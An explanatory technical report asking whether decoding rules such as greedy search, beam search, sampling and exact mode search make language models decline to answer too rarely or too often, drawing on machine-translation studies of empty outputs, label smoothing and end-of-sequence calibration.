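# Does autoregressive decoding bias language models against declining to answer?

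## What decoding is, and what it would mean for it to be biased

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. An autoregressive model does this piece by piece, computing how likely each next piece of text is given the prompt and the text so far. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses these probabilities to produce one particular reply, and an engineer can change the rule without changing the model. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such procedures, distinguishes the model's distribution over replies from the distribution of texts the generator produces. The two distributions can differ, and the question here is whether they differ in a consistent direction for replies that decline to answer.

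No model can answer the question "What did my neighbour have for breakfast today?" In a toy example, a model starts its reply with "They" with probability 0.55 and "I" with probability 0.40, and ends the reply before writing anything with probability 0.05. "They" is always followed by "had", and then by toast (0.30), eggs (0.25), porridge (0.25) or cereal (0.20). "I" is always followed by "don't know". Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.165 for "They had toast", less for each of the other breakfasts, and 0.40 for "I don't know". With the same model, choosing the most likely word at each step therefore produces "They had toast", while choosing the most likely complete reply produces "I don't know". The breakfast replies are more probable in total, but that probability is split four ways, so each one is less likely than "I don't know".

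### From probabilities to text

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^470 different texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to store a probability for each. A model doesn't need to store them, because the chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks the end of a reply. Like any other token, it has a probability at every step, including the first, where choosing it produces an empty reply. A complete reply includes its EOS token, so "I don't know" and "I don't know, perhaps toast" are separate replies with separate probabilities.

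Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. It is fast and deterministic, but it can miss the mode, the single complete output with the highest probability, as it did in the breakfast example. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each by every possible token and retains the most probable results. With a beam of two, it keeps both "They" and "I" after the first step of that example and returns "I don't know." Beam search still isn't guaranteed to find the mode. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains that evaluating the next token can take little computation even when optimizing over complete sequences is hard.

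Sampling picks the next token at random. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature resizes the segments before the throw. A setting below 1 lengthens the long segments at the expense of the short ones, and a setting above 1 makes the lengths more even. Truncated sampling removes the shortest segments and stretches the rest to fill the gap. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives many of these rules, including greedy search, from a single optimization problem. Only the penalty term and the constraints change between rules, and the model's scores for the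 next token enter the problem unaltered.

According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had stopped using beam search by 2026 and now normally sample with some temperature and a top-p cutoff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature of their APIs to 1.0. DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

### Ways of declining

Abstention covers any output that declines to answer, and a decoding rule may have to choose one token or several to produce it. An empty output takes one choice, EOS at the first step. "I don't know" takes several tokens and has many paraphrases, each with its own probability. A refusal, in the narrow sense of declining because a request seems harmful or disallowed, is also a sequence of ordinary words. Developers can instead add a special "no answer" token to the vocabulary, so that declining takes only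 one choice.

Researchers usually classify abstentions by the reason for them. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, lists three: the query may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values. The survey uses "refusal" for all of these, which is broader than the sense above. It also lists five kinds of wording, from a flat statement that the model cannot assist to a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and it allows for partial abstention, as when a reply disclaims knowledge and then guesses anyway. Empty replies are not on the list. A user may well take one for a software fault, and it is doubtful that it communicates ignorance at all. Empty replies are still relevant here because the best-known evidence about decoding and short outputs, which comes from machine translation, concerns empty ones.

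### Abstention mass and decoder bias

To ask whether a decoding rule works against abstention, one needs a baseline. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the model's probability of the complete reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $A$ for the set of replies that decline. The abstention mass is

$$M(x) = \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x).$$

If $g(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a given decoding rule outputs $y$, the decoder bias is

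$$B(x) = \sum_{y \in A} g(y \mid x) - M(x).$$

A negative value means that the rule yields fewer abstentions than the model's probabilities imply. Both terms are specific to this report, and published studies seldom report either quantity directly. In the breakfast case, the abstention mass is 0.45, the combined probability of "I don't know" and the empty reply. The rules compare as follows.

| Decoding rule | Chance of abstaining | Decoder bias |
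|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling, temperature 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Greedy search | 0 | −0.45 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1 | +0.55 |
| Exact search for the mode | 1 | +0.55 |

The signs of these biases depend on the numbers chosen for the toy example. If the probabilities of "They" and "I" were swapped, greedy search would always abstain, and its bias would be +0.40. On any one question, a deterministic rule either always abstains or never does, so its bias is either $1 - M$ or $-M$. Only an average over many questions can show whether the rule tends to abstain too often or too rarely.

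The zero in the top row holds for every model and every prompt. Pure sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with the probability the model gives it, so the chance of drawing a particular reply is the product of those probabilities, which by the chain rule is $p(y \mid x)$. Summing over the replies in $A$ gives $M(x)$. Welleck and colleagues describe this as an equivalence between sampling token by token and sampling whole sequences. A cap on reply length can break the equality, and in a finite batch of samples the share of replies in $A$ will vary around $M(x)$. Apart from these effects, if a model almost never declines under pure sampling, the decoding rule is not the cause.

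The same fact lets us measure the abstention mass by drawing many replies by pure sampling and counting the abstentions. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study the general problem of estimating the average of a text property over a model's distribution. Abstention is one such property, scored 1 or 0, or in between for partial abstention. With a mass of 0.45, a thousand samples give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the mass is only 0.01, the same number of samples contains about ten abstentions, and the standard error is nearly a third of the estimate. Re and colleagues reduce the variance of such estimates by reusing the next-token probabilities that sampling already computes. For one yes-or-no property, whether a detector flags a text as watermarked, the median reduction was a moderate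 36 per cent.

### Why writing from left to right is neutral

It is tempting to blame the autoregressive form itself, on the thought that a model which writes from left to right commits to an answer before the option of declining comes up. The mathematics gives no support to this. Start from any probabilities whatever for complete replies. The probability of a first token is then the total for all replies that begin with it, and later tokens work the same way. For stopping, Re and colleagues give the rule

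$$p(\text{EOS} \mid y) = \frac{p(y)}{\vec{p}(y)},$$

where $\vec{p}(y)$ is the total probability of all texts that begin with $y$, including $y$ itself. Multiplied together, these conditional probabilities return the original distribution exactly. A model that declines the breakfast question 99 times in a hundred is as easy to write in this form as one that never does. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) arrives at the same place from energy-based models, which score a whole sequence at once: any such distribution over sequences factorizes exactly, in a fixed order, by the chain rule.

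The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist. Computing one exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so a neural network learns an estimate instead. That estimate can be wrong for EOS, as for any other token. Any bias against declining that arises in the process must therefore come from the decoding rule, badly estimated probabilities, or a combination of the two. For example, slightly overestimating the probability of stopping immediately has little effect when the rule is sampling, but it may determine the result when the rule searches for the most probable sequence.

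Apart from any effect of decoding or estimation error, a model may decline too rarely because its training data implies too little abstention. In the breakfast example, the proper rate of declining is 100 per cent, since nobody could answer from the prompt. If the training data implied a rate of only 60 per cent on questions of this type, then of the 100-point shortfall under greedy search, 40 points would come from the data, 15 from the model's imperfect estimate of the data (0.45 instead of 0.60), and 45 from the decoding rule. Someone who reads only the output can see that the model bluffs, but cannot tell how much each source contributes.

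Work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer, shows that one plausible explanation for failures to abstain is that models assign little probability to abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that these models often fail to abstain even when their reasoning shows signs of recognizing that a question is unanswerable. Training and grading that reward guessing over abstaining could produce this behavior under any decoding rule.

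### What would settle the question

The experiment that would settle the question keeps the weights and the prompt fixed, varies the decoding rule, and counts abstentions under each rule. Ideally one of the rules is pure sampling at temperature 1, because its abstention rate estimates the total probability the model assigns to abstaining.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) comes close to this design. Three Qwen3 models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had to choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or reply "None" if no tool fitted. Lee tested them in English and Korean, using byte-identical prompts to compare free generation with a decoder that could emit only the ten tool names or "None". On requests where "None" was correct, the restriction changed accuracy by between −29.5 and +1.5 percentage points across the six combinations of model and language, with a statistically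 clear loss in four and a clear gain in none. Changing only the decoder can therefore greatly reduce abstention even when declining remains possible, at least in small models under a tight output format. However, all conditions ran at temperature 0, so the experiment compares two deterministic rules and does not measure how much probability the models gave to abstaining.

Lee's middle condition, free generation cut off at the end of the first line, shows how such a comparison can mislead. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut-off lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points and the restriction to permitted names then raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the first and last conditions would have shown almost no effect. Much of the recovery also came from answers becoming readable. Of the 698 abstentions that the restriction turned from wrong to right across the study, 545 had contained no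 readable answer before. Net rates can also hide changes when a new rule gains abstentions on some inputs and loses them on others. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), a study of questions about images, addresses this by pairing the full responses from two decoding rules on each input where the model should abstain, and counting the transitions.

The prompt has to be held fixed because changing it can, by itself, greatly change the probability of abstaining. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to the permitted answers on true-or-false questions that all had a definite answer, and three commercial models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time on average. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, on the models that allowed it, changed the rate by at most 7.4 points. Repeated runs also matter, because a model may refuse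 a prompt in one run and answer it in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused a prompt, and compared the result of a single run with the verdict from five. The two agreed 98.7 per cent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.0.

For many commercial models, outsiders can no longer run the experiment. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page on an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Controlled tests therefore have to rely largely on open-weight models, which are often much smaller. The settings allowed for the Anthropic model are very close to pure sampling, so its decoder bias should be small, however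 often it declines, unless the provider makes some further adjustment that users can't see.

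## Why the single most probable output is often an empty one

The best-known result on short outputs in machine translation comes from exact search for the mode, the single most probable output, which nobody uses as a decoding rule in practice. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that a standard translation model gave its highest probability to the empty translation for more than half of their test sentences. These were ordinary news sentences with good translations, so there was no reason to decline to translate them. The result still bears on abstention, because the arithmetic that ranks an empty string above every good translation can also rank a short stock reply, such as "I don't know", above every good answer.

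### How exact search finds the mode

There are too many possible translations to check one by one, so Stahlberg and Byrne used the fact that each added token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1. A partial translation therefore never becomes more probable as it grows. Once it is less probable than some complete translation, all its continuations are too, and the search can skip them.

The search starts from the translation that beam search returns and uses its probability as the score to beat. It then works depth first, extending one partial translation as far as it can before going back to try another, and abandons any whose probability falls below that score. Completing a more probable translation raises the score to beat. At each step the program tries the EOS token first, because an early complete translation often lets it skip more of the remaining options. When nothing is left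 to try, the most probable complete translation found is certain to be the mode.

In the breakfast example, suppose the search starts with "They had toast", which has a probability of 0.165. The empty reply has a probability of only 0.05, so the search rejects it. "They" has 0.55, which is high enough to continue, but adding eggs, porridge or cereal brings the total below 0.165. "I" has 0.40 and always continues as "I don't know", so that full reply also has 0.40 and becomes the best so far. No other candidates remain, so "I don't know" is the mode.

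Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set, using Transformer base, a small early version of the architecture behind most current language models. The table compares exact search with two practical rules. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Decoding rule | Empty outputs | Outputs that missed the mode | Length relative to human translation | BLEU |
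|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0% | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 0% | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 51.8% | 0% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

Greedy and beam search translated well only because they so often made search errors, meaning they failed to find the most probable translation. Both discard the empty translation early, when many partial translations are still more probable. Beam search with a width of 100 was ten times slower and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne called it "highly unsatisfactory" that translation should depend on making the right number of search errors.

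The problem occurred in all four models. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network and 41.2% with a convolutional one. A larger Transformer, the best translator of the four, had the lowest rate, 25.8%. But quality alone does not predict the rate, since Transformer base translated better than both older designs and had more empty modes than either. Sentence length also had a large effect, and the mode was almost always empty for source sentences of more than 40 tokens.

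### Empty modes in language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran the same search on models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a method that needed less memory. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the technical name for decoding by searching for the mode.) They first reproduced the translation result with a Chinese–English model, whose mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. A small GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a short story, had an empty mode for 28.7% of 1,571 stories.

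Yoshida and colleagues then gave three related models 1,000 instructions of the sort people give to a chatbot. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta trained only to continue text, the single most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two models that other developers made by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. The researchers did not find the drop surprising, since the fine-tuning examples always contained full responses. The typical probability of an empty reply also fell, from about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA to 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco.

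Some modes contained text but no answer. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of it. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the placeholder "nooutput", the closest thing in these experiments to a stock abstention. Including empty replies, Alpaca's mode was effectively a non-response for about a fifth of the prompts.

### How a rare reply can outrank every good one

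Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be empty. Good outputs usually come in many wordings, which split the available probability, so a bad output with only one wording, such as an empty one, can be more probable than any single good one.

Suppose that there are $N$ equally likely good outputs and $K$ equally likely bad ones, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are bad. A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/K$. The bad outputs come out ahead when

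$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{K}{K+N}.$$

Suppose a very simple sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones. The threshold is then 10/30, so the mode is a good translation unless more than a third of the training examples are bad. Yoshida and colleagues then consider the abstract of a scientific paper, which they suppose has $2^{100}$ good versions. The threshold falls to about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. One bad training example in a trillion would be far more than enough to give a perfect model a bad mode, yet sampling from that model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

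Length affects which output is most probable because the number of good outputs tends to multiply with every extra token. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on pretrained models, illustrates this with texts made only of the letters a and b, where all texts of the same length are equally likely. If 1% of texts are empty and 20% have ten letters, each of the 1,024 possible ten-letter texts has a probability of about 0.02%, so the empty text is about fifty times as likely as any one of them. Typical texts can be arbitrarily long while the most probable text is still the empty one, provided that the probability of each length grows slowly enough.

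The translation data fit this account. As source sentences got longer, the Chinese–English model gave the empty translation a lower probability, but the empty translation was more often the most probable output. The probability of the best full translation must therefore have fallen even faster. For one headline about a bomb attack in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, while the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about 1 in 15,000.

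Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length, for lengths up to 12 tokens. The results were nearly always fluent and relevant as long as the length left room for a complete sentence. The model could evidently rank translations of the same length sensibly, even when an empty one was more probable than any of them.

Real models can still make errors. The story model gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than its training data, because the fine-tuning stories were much cleaner than translation data. They suspect that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned earlier about when to stop. Whatever the cause, their argument explains why such a small error is enough to make the empty output the most probable one.

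### What the argument predicts for "I don't know"

A fixed "I don't know" is a single output, so $K = 1$ and the threshold is $1/(1+N)$. If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, "I don't know" becomes the mode once its probability exceeds 1 in 1,001. If that probability is 1%, pure sampling declines in about one draw in a hundred, while exact search declines every time, a decoder bias of +0.99. A request for a long, open-ended answer has far more than 1,000 possible replies. One of the prompts for which Guanaco's mode was empty was a request for a plan for a road trip across northern Italy.

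Exact search can instead favour answering when a question has a one-word answer. If the model puts all its answering probability on that word, "I don't know" needs more than half of the total probability for exact search to choose it. If the model has several ways of declining, their combined probability must be higher still. Suppose the one-word answer has a probability of 0.30, and five equally likely abstentions share the other 0.70. Each abstention has a probability of 0.14, so exact search returns the answer, although the model would decline in 70% of samples. The decoder bias is −0.70. Exact search therefore favours whichever side has more of its probability in one string, and has no built-in preference for abstaining.

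LLaMA's modes show the same division. Most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, such as the name of Google's email service, for which the mode was "Gmail". These short modes were not always right. For a question about the first British instrumental to top the US charts, Alpaca's mode was a sentence naming "Apache" by The Shadows, with a probability of about 15%. The reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados. Guanaco's mode for "Is Daft Punk still together?" was "Yes, they are", though the duo split up in 2021. In both cases, "I don't know" would have been a better answer.

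A model that is unsure of a fact may instead spread its probability over many guesses. With 50 equally likely guesses, "I don't know" needs only about 2% of the probability to be the most probable output. So on factual questions, exact search should make a model more likely to decline when its guesses are scattered and less likely to when it is confidently wrong.

Tasks with very few correct outputs can test the general argument. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that produce inflected forms of words in 90 languages, such as *Brüder*, the genitive plural of the German *Bruder*. The empty string was never the mode of their Transformer. The most probable form typically had a probability of about 0.54, against 0.0014 for the empty string. A shortage of data could still produce empty modes. In Zarma, a West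 African language with only 56 training examples, a different type of model had an empty mode for 81% of test items. Forster and colleagues could not tell whether empty modes in translation models are due more to the number of valid outputs or to having too little data for so hard a task.

The most probable output, or mode, may often be empty because many different outputs are valid. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same architecture for both. It measured ambiguity by how much several human versions of the same sentence differed. In grammar correction, which is less ambiguous, the mode held 40% of the probability on average and was not too short, and beams wider than 10 always found it. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than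 20% of sentences in every language pair. Within translation, the 100 most probable candidates together held less probability when the sentence was more ambiguous. The training procedures for the two tasks differed, so the comparison does not completely isolate ambiguity, but it does show that the architecture alone is not enough to make modes too short.

### Whether the mode represents the model

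Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to judging a model by its mode at all. An example from Aboulalaâ helps explain why. Each independent draw gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise. Over a hundred draws, the most probable sequence is all 1s, but its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion, and nearly every sequence that occurs has around twenty 0s. The mode is therefore a misleading description of what the process produces, even though it is the single most likely sequence.

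Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 pure samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. The empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared an average of 1.2 times per thousand samples. The rest of the probability was spread so thinly over other translations that, for the German test sets, a thousand samples covered only 7% to 9% of the probability.

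If an empty translation has a probability of 0.001 but is still the mode, exact search always returns it. The decoder bias is then +0.999, and almost all of the empty outputs come from the decoding rule. Stahlberg and Byrne describe the same behaviour as a model error. Both descriptions can be right, because giving the empty translation a tenth of a percentage point too much probability would be enough to make it the mode. Eikema (2024) argues in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* that we should expect poor modes in any model that has to handle inputs it has never seen, because generalizing spreads its probability out.

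As an alternative, Eikema and Aziz tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, the method beat beam search on average for the language pairs with little training data, though not for German.

The same could happen to a lone "I don't know". Suppose similarity in the breakfast example is the share of words that match. "They had toast" shares two of its three words with every other breakfast reply, so its average similarity across the model's distribution is 0.42. "I don't know" matches only itself and scores 0.40. The rule would choose toast, even though "I don't know" is by far the most probable single reply. If the measure gave no credit for naming the wrong breakfast, the rule would choose "I don't know". Giving up the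 search for the mode can therefore replace a bias towards abstaining with a bias against it, depending on how the rule scores partial agreement.

### Evidence from newer models

The most recent models with published exact modes seem to be the LLaMA-7B family, from 2023. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) leaves out exact search as intractable, and beams of around 200 as requiring too much computation. Other evidence is indirect. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) reports that greedy search in language models still consistently produces less probable text than beam search, even over a small number of tokens. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested wider beams on a language model fine-tuned for translation. Word overlap with the human translations improved and scores for meaning barely changed, without the sharp loss of quality seen in older systems. Perhaps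 the model had better modes, or the beams were still too narrow to reach the bad ones.

Fine-tuning for instruction following and human preferences should make empty modes less common, because it leaves fewer competing wordings. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens among which a model is effectively choosing. Such tuning typically cut the factor two- to fivefold, and at the start of a reply by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. If the factor fell from 4 to 2 throughout a 20-token reply, the effective number of replies would drop from about a trillion to about a million. A fixed "I don't know" would then need a probability of about one in a million to be the mode, instead of one in a trillion.

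One in a million is still a low probability, and longer replies can undo the gain. At a branching factor of 1.2, a reply of 1,000 tokens has about $10^{79}$ effective versions. For current models that write at length, a short stock string may therefore be more probable than any full reply. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and confirming it would require an exact search or another way to bound the probability of the most likely long reply.

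### How far an empty string resembles an abstention

Whether the mode was empty depended mainly on how many ways there were to answer the question, whereas a considered abstention depends on whether the model can answer it. LLaMA's mode was empty for "What is the purpose of a shot clock in basketball?", which has a straightforward answer. For "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" the mode was "My favorite ice cream flavor is chocolate", although a language model has no favourite flavour and might well have declined to answer.

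Fine-tuning on examples that always contain a response makes empty replies less likely, but if some of those responses are "I don't know", it also makes that reply more likely. Guanaco's low rate of empty modes therefore doesn't show how often such a reply would be the most probable output of a model trained to give it.

Alpaca's "nooutput" is a closer parallel, because it is ordinary text that the model could learn to use in place of an answer. It was the mode for 46 prompts, but Yoshida and colleagues do not report whether Alpaca was unable to answer them, so the placeholder may have had as little to do with ignorance as the empty replies did. A direct test would be to run exact search on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions.

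## Errors in the probability of stopping

Tiny errors in the probability of stopping can make an empty output the most likely one, but translation models make much larger errors, in both directions. A chat model usually abstains in words, such as "I don't know", before it emits EOS. Such errors would therefore matter after those words, where the probability of EOS helps determine whether the reply stops or goes on to a guess.

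### How to measure the calibration of one token

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 1,000 predictions made with a probability of 0.8, about 800 should be correct. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on six published models. They gave each model a source sentence and the beginning of its human translation, then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the token the translator had used. They sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Their version includes every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, because beam search also uses the probabilities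 of tokens other than the most likely one.

The same comparison works for a single token. If a model gives EOS a probability of 0.9 at a hundred points, the human translation should end at about 90 of them. EOS was far worse calibrated than other frequent tokens. In one recurrent English–German model, only 60% of the EOS predictions made with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 were correct. The recurrent models overestimated EOS, while the Transformer underestimated it. The Transformer was also trained differently, so either the architecture or the training could have reversed the error. Either way, translation models have no general tendency to stop too readily.

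Calibration errors can change the output even when every token keeps its rank. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct output is "That's awesome". The model should start with "That's" with probability 0.7 and "It's" with 0.3, but it estimates 0.6 and 0.4. The next word is "awesome" with probability 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" with probability 0.91 after "It's". With the correct first-word probabilities, "That's awesome" is more likely than "It's ok" (0.42 against 0.27). With the model's estimates, "It's ok" is slightly more likely (0.364 against 0.360). Greedy search still returns "That's awesome", because "That's" remains the more likely first word, but beam search with a width of two returns "It's ok".

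Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that the models made too little use of one signal, how much of the source sentence they had already translated. They counted a source token as covered once the model had paid it enough attention, in the technical sense of the weight that the model gives each source token when choosing the next word. With $c_t$ as the share of source tokens covered by step $t$, they added this term to the score of EOS:

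$$\log \sigma\big(w_1(c_t - w_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned from data. The term is always negative and lowers the probability of EOS most when the model has covered little of the source. A small network then rescaled the probabilities of all tokens.

The calibration error fell in all six models, in the worst case from 9.8% to 3.5%. Translation quality improved by up to 0.4 BLEU, and in most models wider beams reduced quality less than before. Because the two steps were applied together, these results don't isolate the effect of correcting EOS. The method also has no obvious equivalent in chat, where a question rarely determines how much the reply has to cover.

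These tests always supplied the human translator's earlier words, but in real use a model continues from its own. In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in both situations for an English–German Transformer. The average gap was 1.39 points after human text and 15.83 points after the model's own output. These figures pool all tokens, not just the end-of-sentence token, but they suggest that tests on human text can make a model look much better calibrated than it is in use.

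### Why the empty output is not improbable enough

A calibration plot for EOS mostly reflects the ends of sentences, where EOS is often likely, but an empty output depends on the probability of EOS at the first step, which is tiny. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, asked why that probability isn't even smaller. They had removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, so the models never saw an empty translation. With a beam size of 512, their German–English Transformer still returned an empty output for 52.5% of 200 test sentences.

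Part of the explanation is label smoothing, a common training method that sets the target probability of the correct token to about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. It is meant to curb overconfidence, but it also adds a small penalty at every token, which adds up over a long output. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-word translation, using average log-probabilities from their German–English models. Log-probabilities closer to zero indicate more probable outputs.

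| Training | Average per word | 20-word translation | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | −0.40 | −8.0 | −8.94 |
| With label smoothing | −0.51 | −10.2 | −9.41 |

Without smoothing, the full translation is more probable than the empty one, and smoothing reverses the order. In this pair of models, smoothing made the empty output slightly less probable, but it lowered the probability of the full translation more. At these averages, the longest translation that can still be more probable than the empty one falls from 22 words to 18 with smoothing.

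*The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) derives the size of the penalty. A model that fits its smoothed training targets perfectly multiplies the probability of each plausible token by about 0.9. This adds $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$ per token to the log-probability of an output, very close to the drop of 0.11 in the table. Smoothing also gives every token, including EOS, a minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the minimum is about 1 in 320,000, so any output of more than 121 tokens must be less probable than the empty one, whatever the input.

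Liang and colleagues also reversed the smoothing at decoding time, by subtracting a small constant from each token's probability and rescaling what remained. On English–German translation, this raised BLEU from 37.2 to as much as 39.3 with a beam of 200, but by at most 0.3 with a beam of 4. The correction has no effect on greedy search, because it doesn't change the order of the tokens at each step, and it has little effect on sampling. The error therefore mainly affects decoding rules that compare whole outputs of different lengths.

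Label smoothing can't be the main cause, though. When Shi and colleagues trained without it, 43% of the German–English outputs were still empty. Their other explanation is that every sentence ends with the same EOS token, whatever its length. The model scores EOS at every step by comparing its current internal state with the same fixed vector, so learning that EOS is likely after 15, 20 or 25 words also makes it somewhat more likely before the first word. EOS ought to be among the least likely tokens at that step, but in the smoothed German–English model its average log-probability there was −9.41, compared with −17.67 for the least likely word.

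If this is right, the leak should be worse when the length of a translation is harder to predict from the source. Shi and colleagues tested this by removing English–German training pairs with unusual lengths. Keeping the most frequent 75% of target lengths for each source length cut the empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping 50% cut them to 1%. Other factors also affect the rate, since the lengths in the Japanese–Chinese data were about as unpredictable as those in the 75% set, yet the model trained on that data had only 2% empty outputs.

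They then used a different EOS token for each translation length. The token for length zero never occurred in training, so the model learned to give it almost no probability. The share of German-to-English outputs that were empty fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The new tokens were also exempt from label smoothing, but removing smoothing altogether had still left 43% of outputs empty, so most of the improvement must come from separating the tokens.

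This result limits the relevance here of Yoshida and colleagues' argument that the most probable output can be empty even under a perfect model. A perfect model of data without empty translations would give the empty output zero probability, so these empty outputs were model errors.

### Label bias and the margin between long and short outputs

An older explanation is that the error comes from assigning probabilities one token at a time. Murray and Chiang (2018) call this problem label bias in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. The probabilities of all possible continuations of a partial output must add up to 1, so if the model gives the partial output too much probability, later steps cannot remove the excess.

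Their example is a model that translates *un hélicoptère* word by word and sees only *un* at first. *Un* doesn't determine whether the translation should start with "a" or "an", so the model gives "an" too much probability. The probability of "a" is then split among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "an" can only continue as "autogyro". As a result, "an autogyro" can become the most probable translation even though "a" was the more likely first word. EOS is the extreme case because nothing follows it, so its probability is never divided.

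Murray and Chiang describe the log-probability of the empty translation as a budget, because a full translation must stay above it to win. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation had already fallen below that by the third step. However, the end-of-sequence token ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens, so beam search could keep the empty translation only with a very wide beam. With a beam of 1,000, a Russian–English model returned an empty translation for 37.3% of sentences.

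Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, reject the classic label-bias proof for such models, because it assumes that part of the input is still hidden when the model chooses a token. A translation model sees the whole source sentence from the start, and the chain rule can represent any distribution exactly. They blame training instead. At each position, training teaches the model to prefer the correct token to the alternatives, and the pressure eases once the preference is clear. But a long correct output also has to pay for all its later tokens. If $m_L$ is the log-probability advantage of its first token over a wrong one-token output, and $m_R$ is the total log-probability of the tokens that follow, its overall advantage is

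$$m_g = m_L + m_R.$$

Since $m_R$ is always negative and its magnitude tends to grow with length, a model can assign a higher probability to the correct first token and still rank the short wrong output higher.

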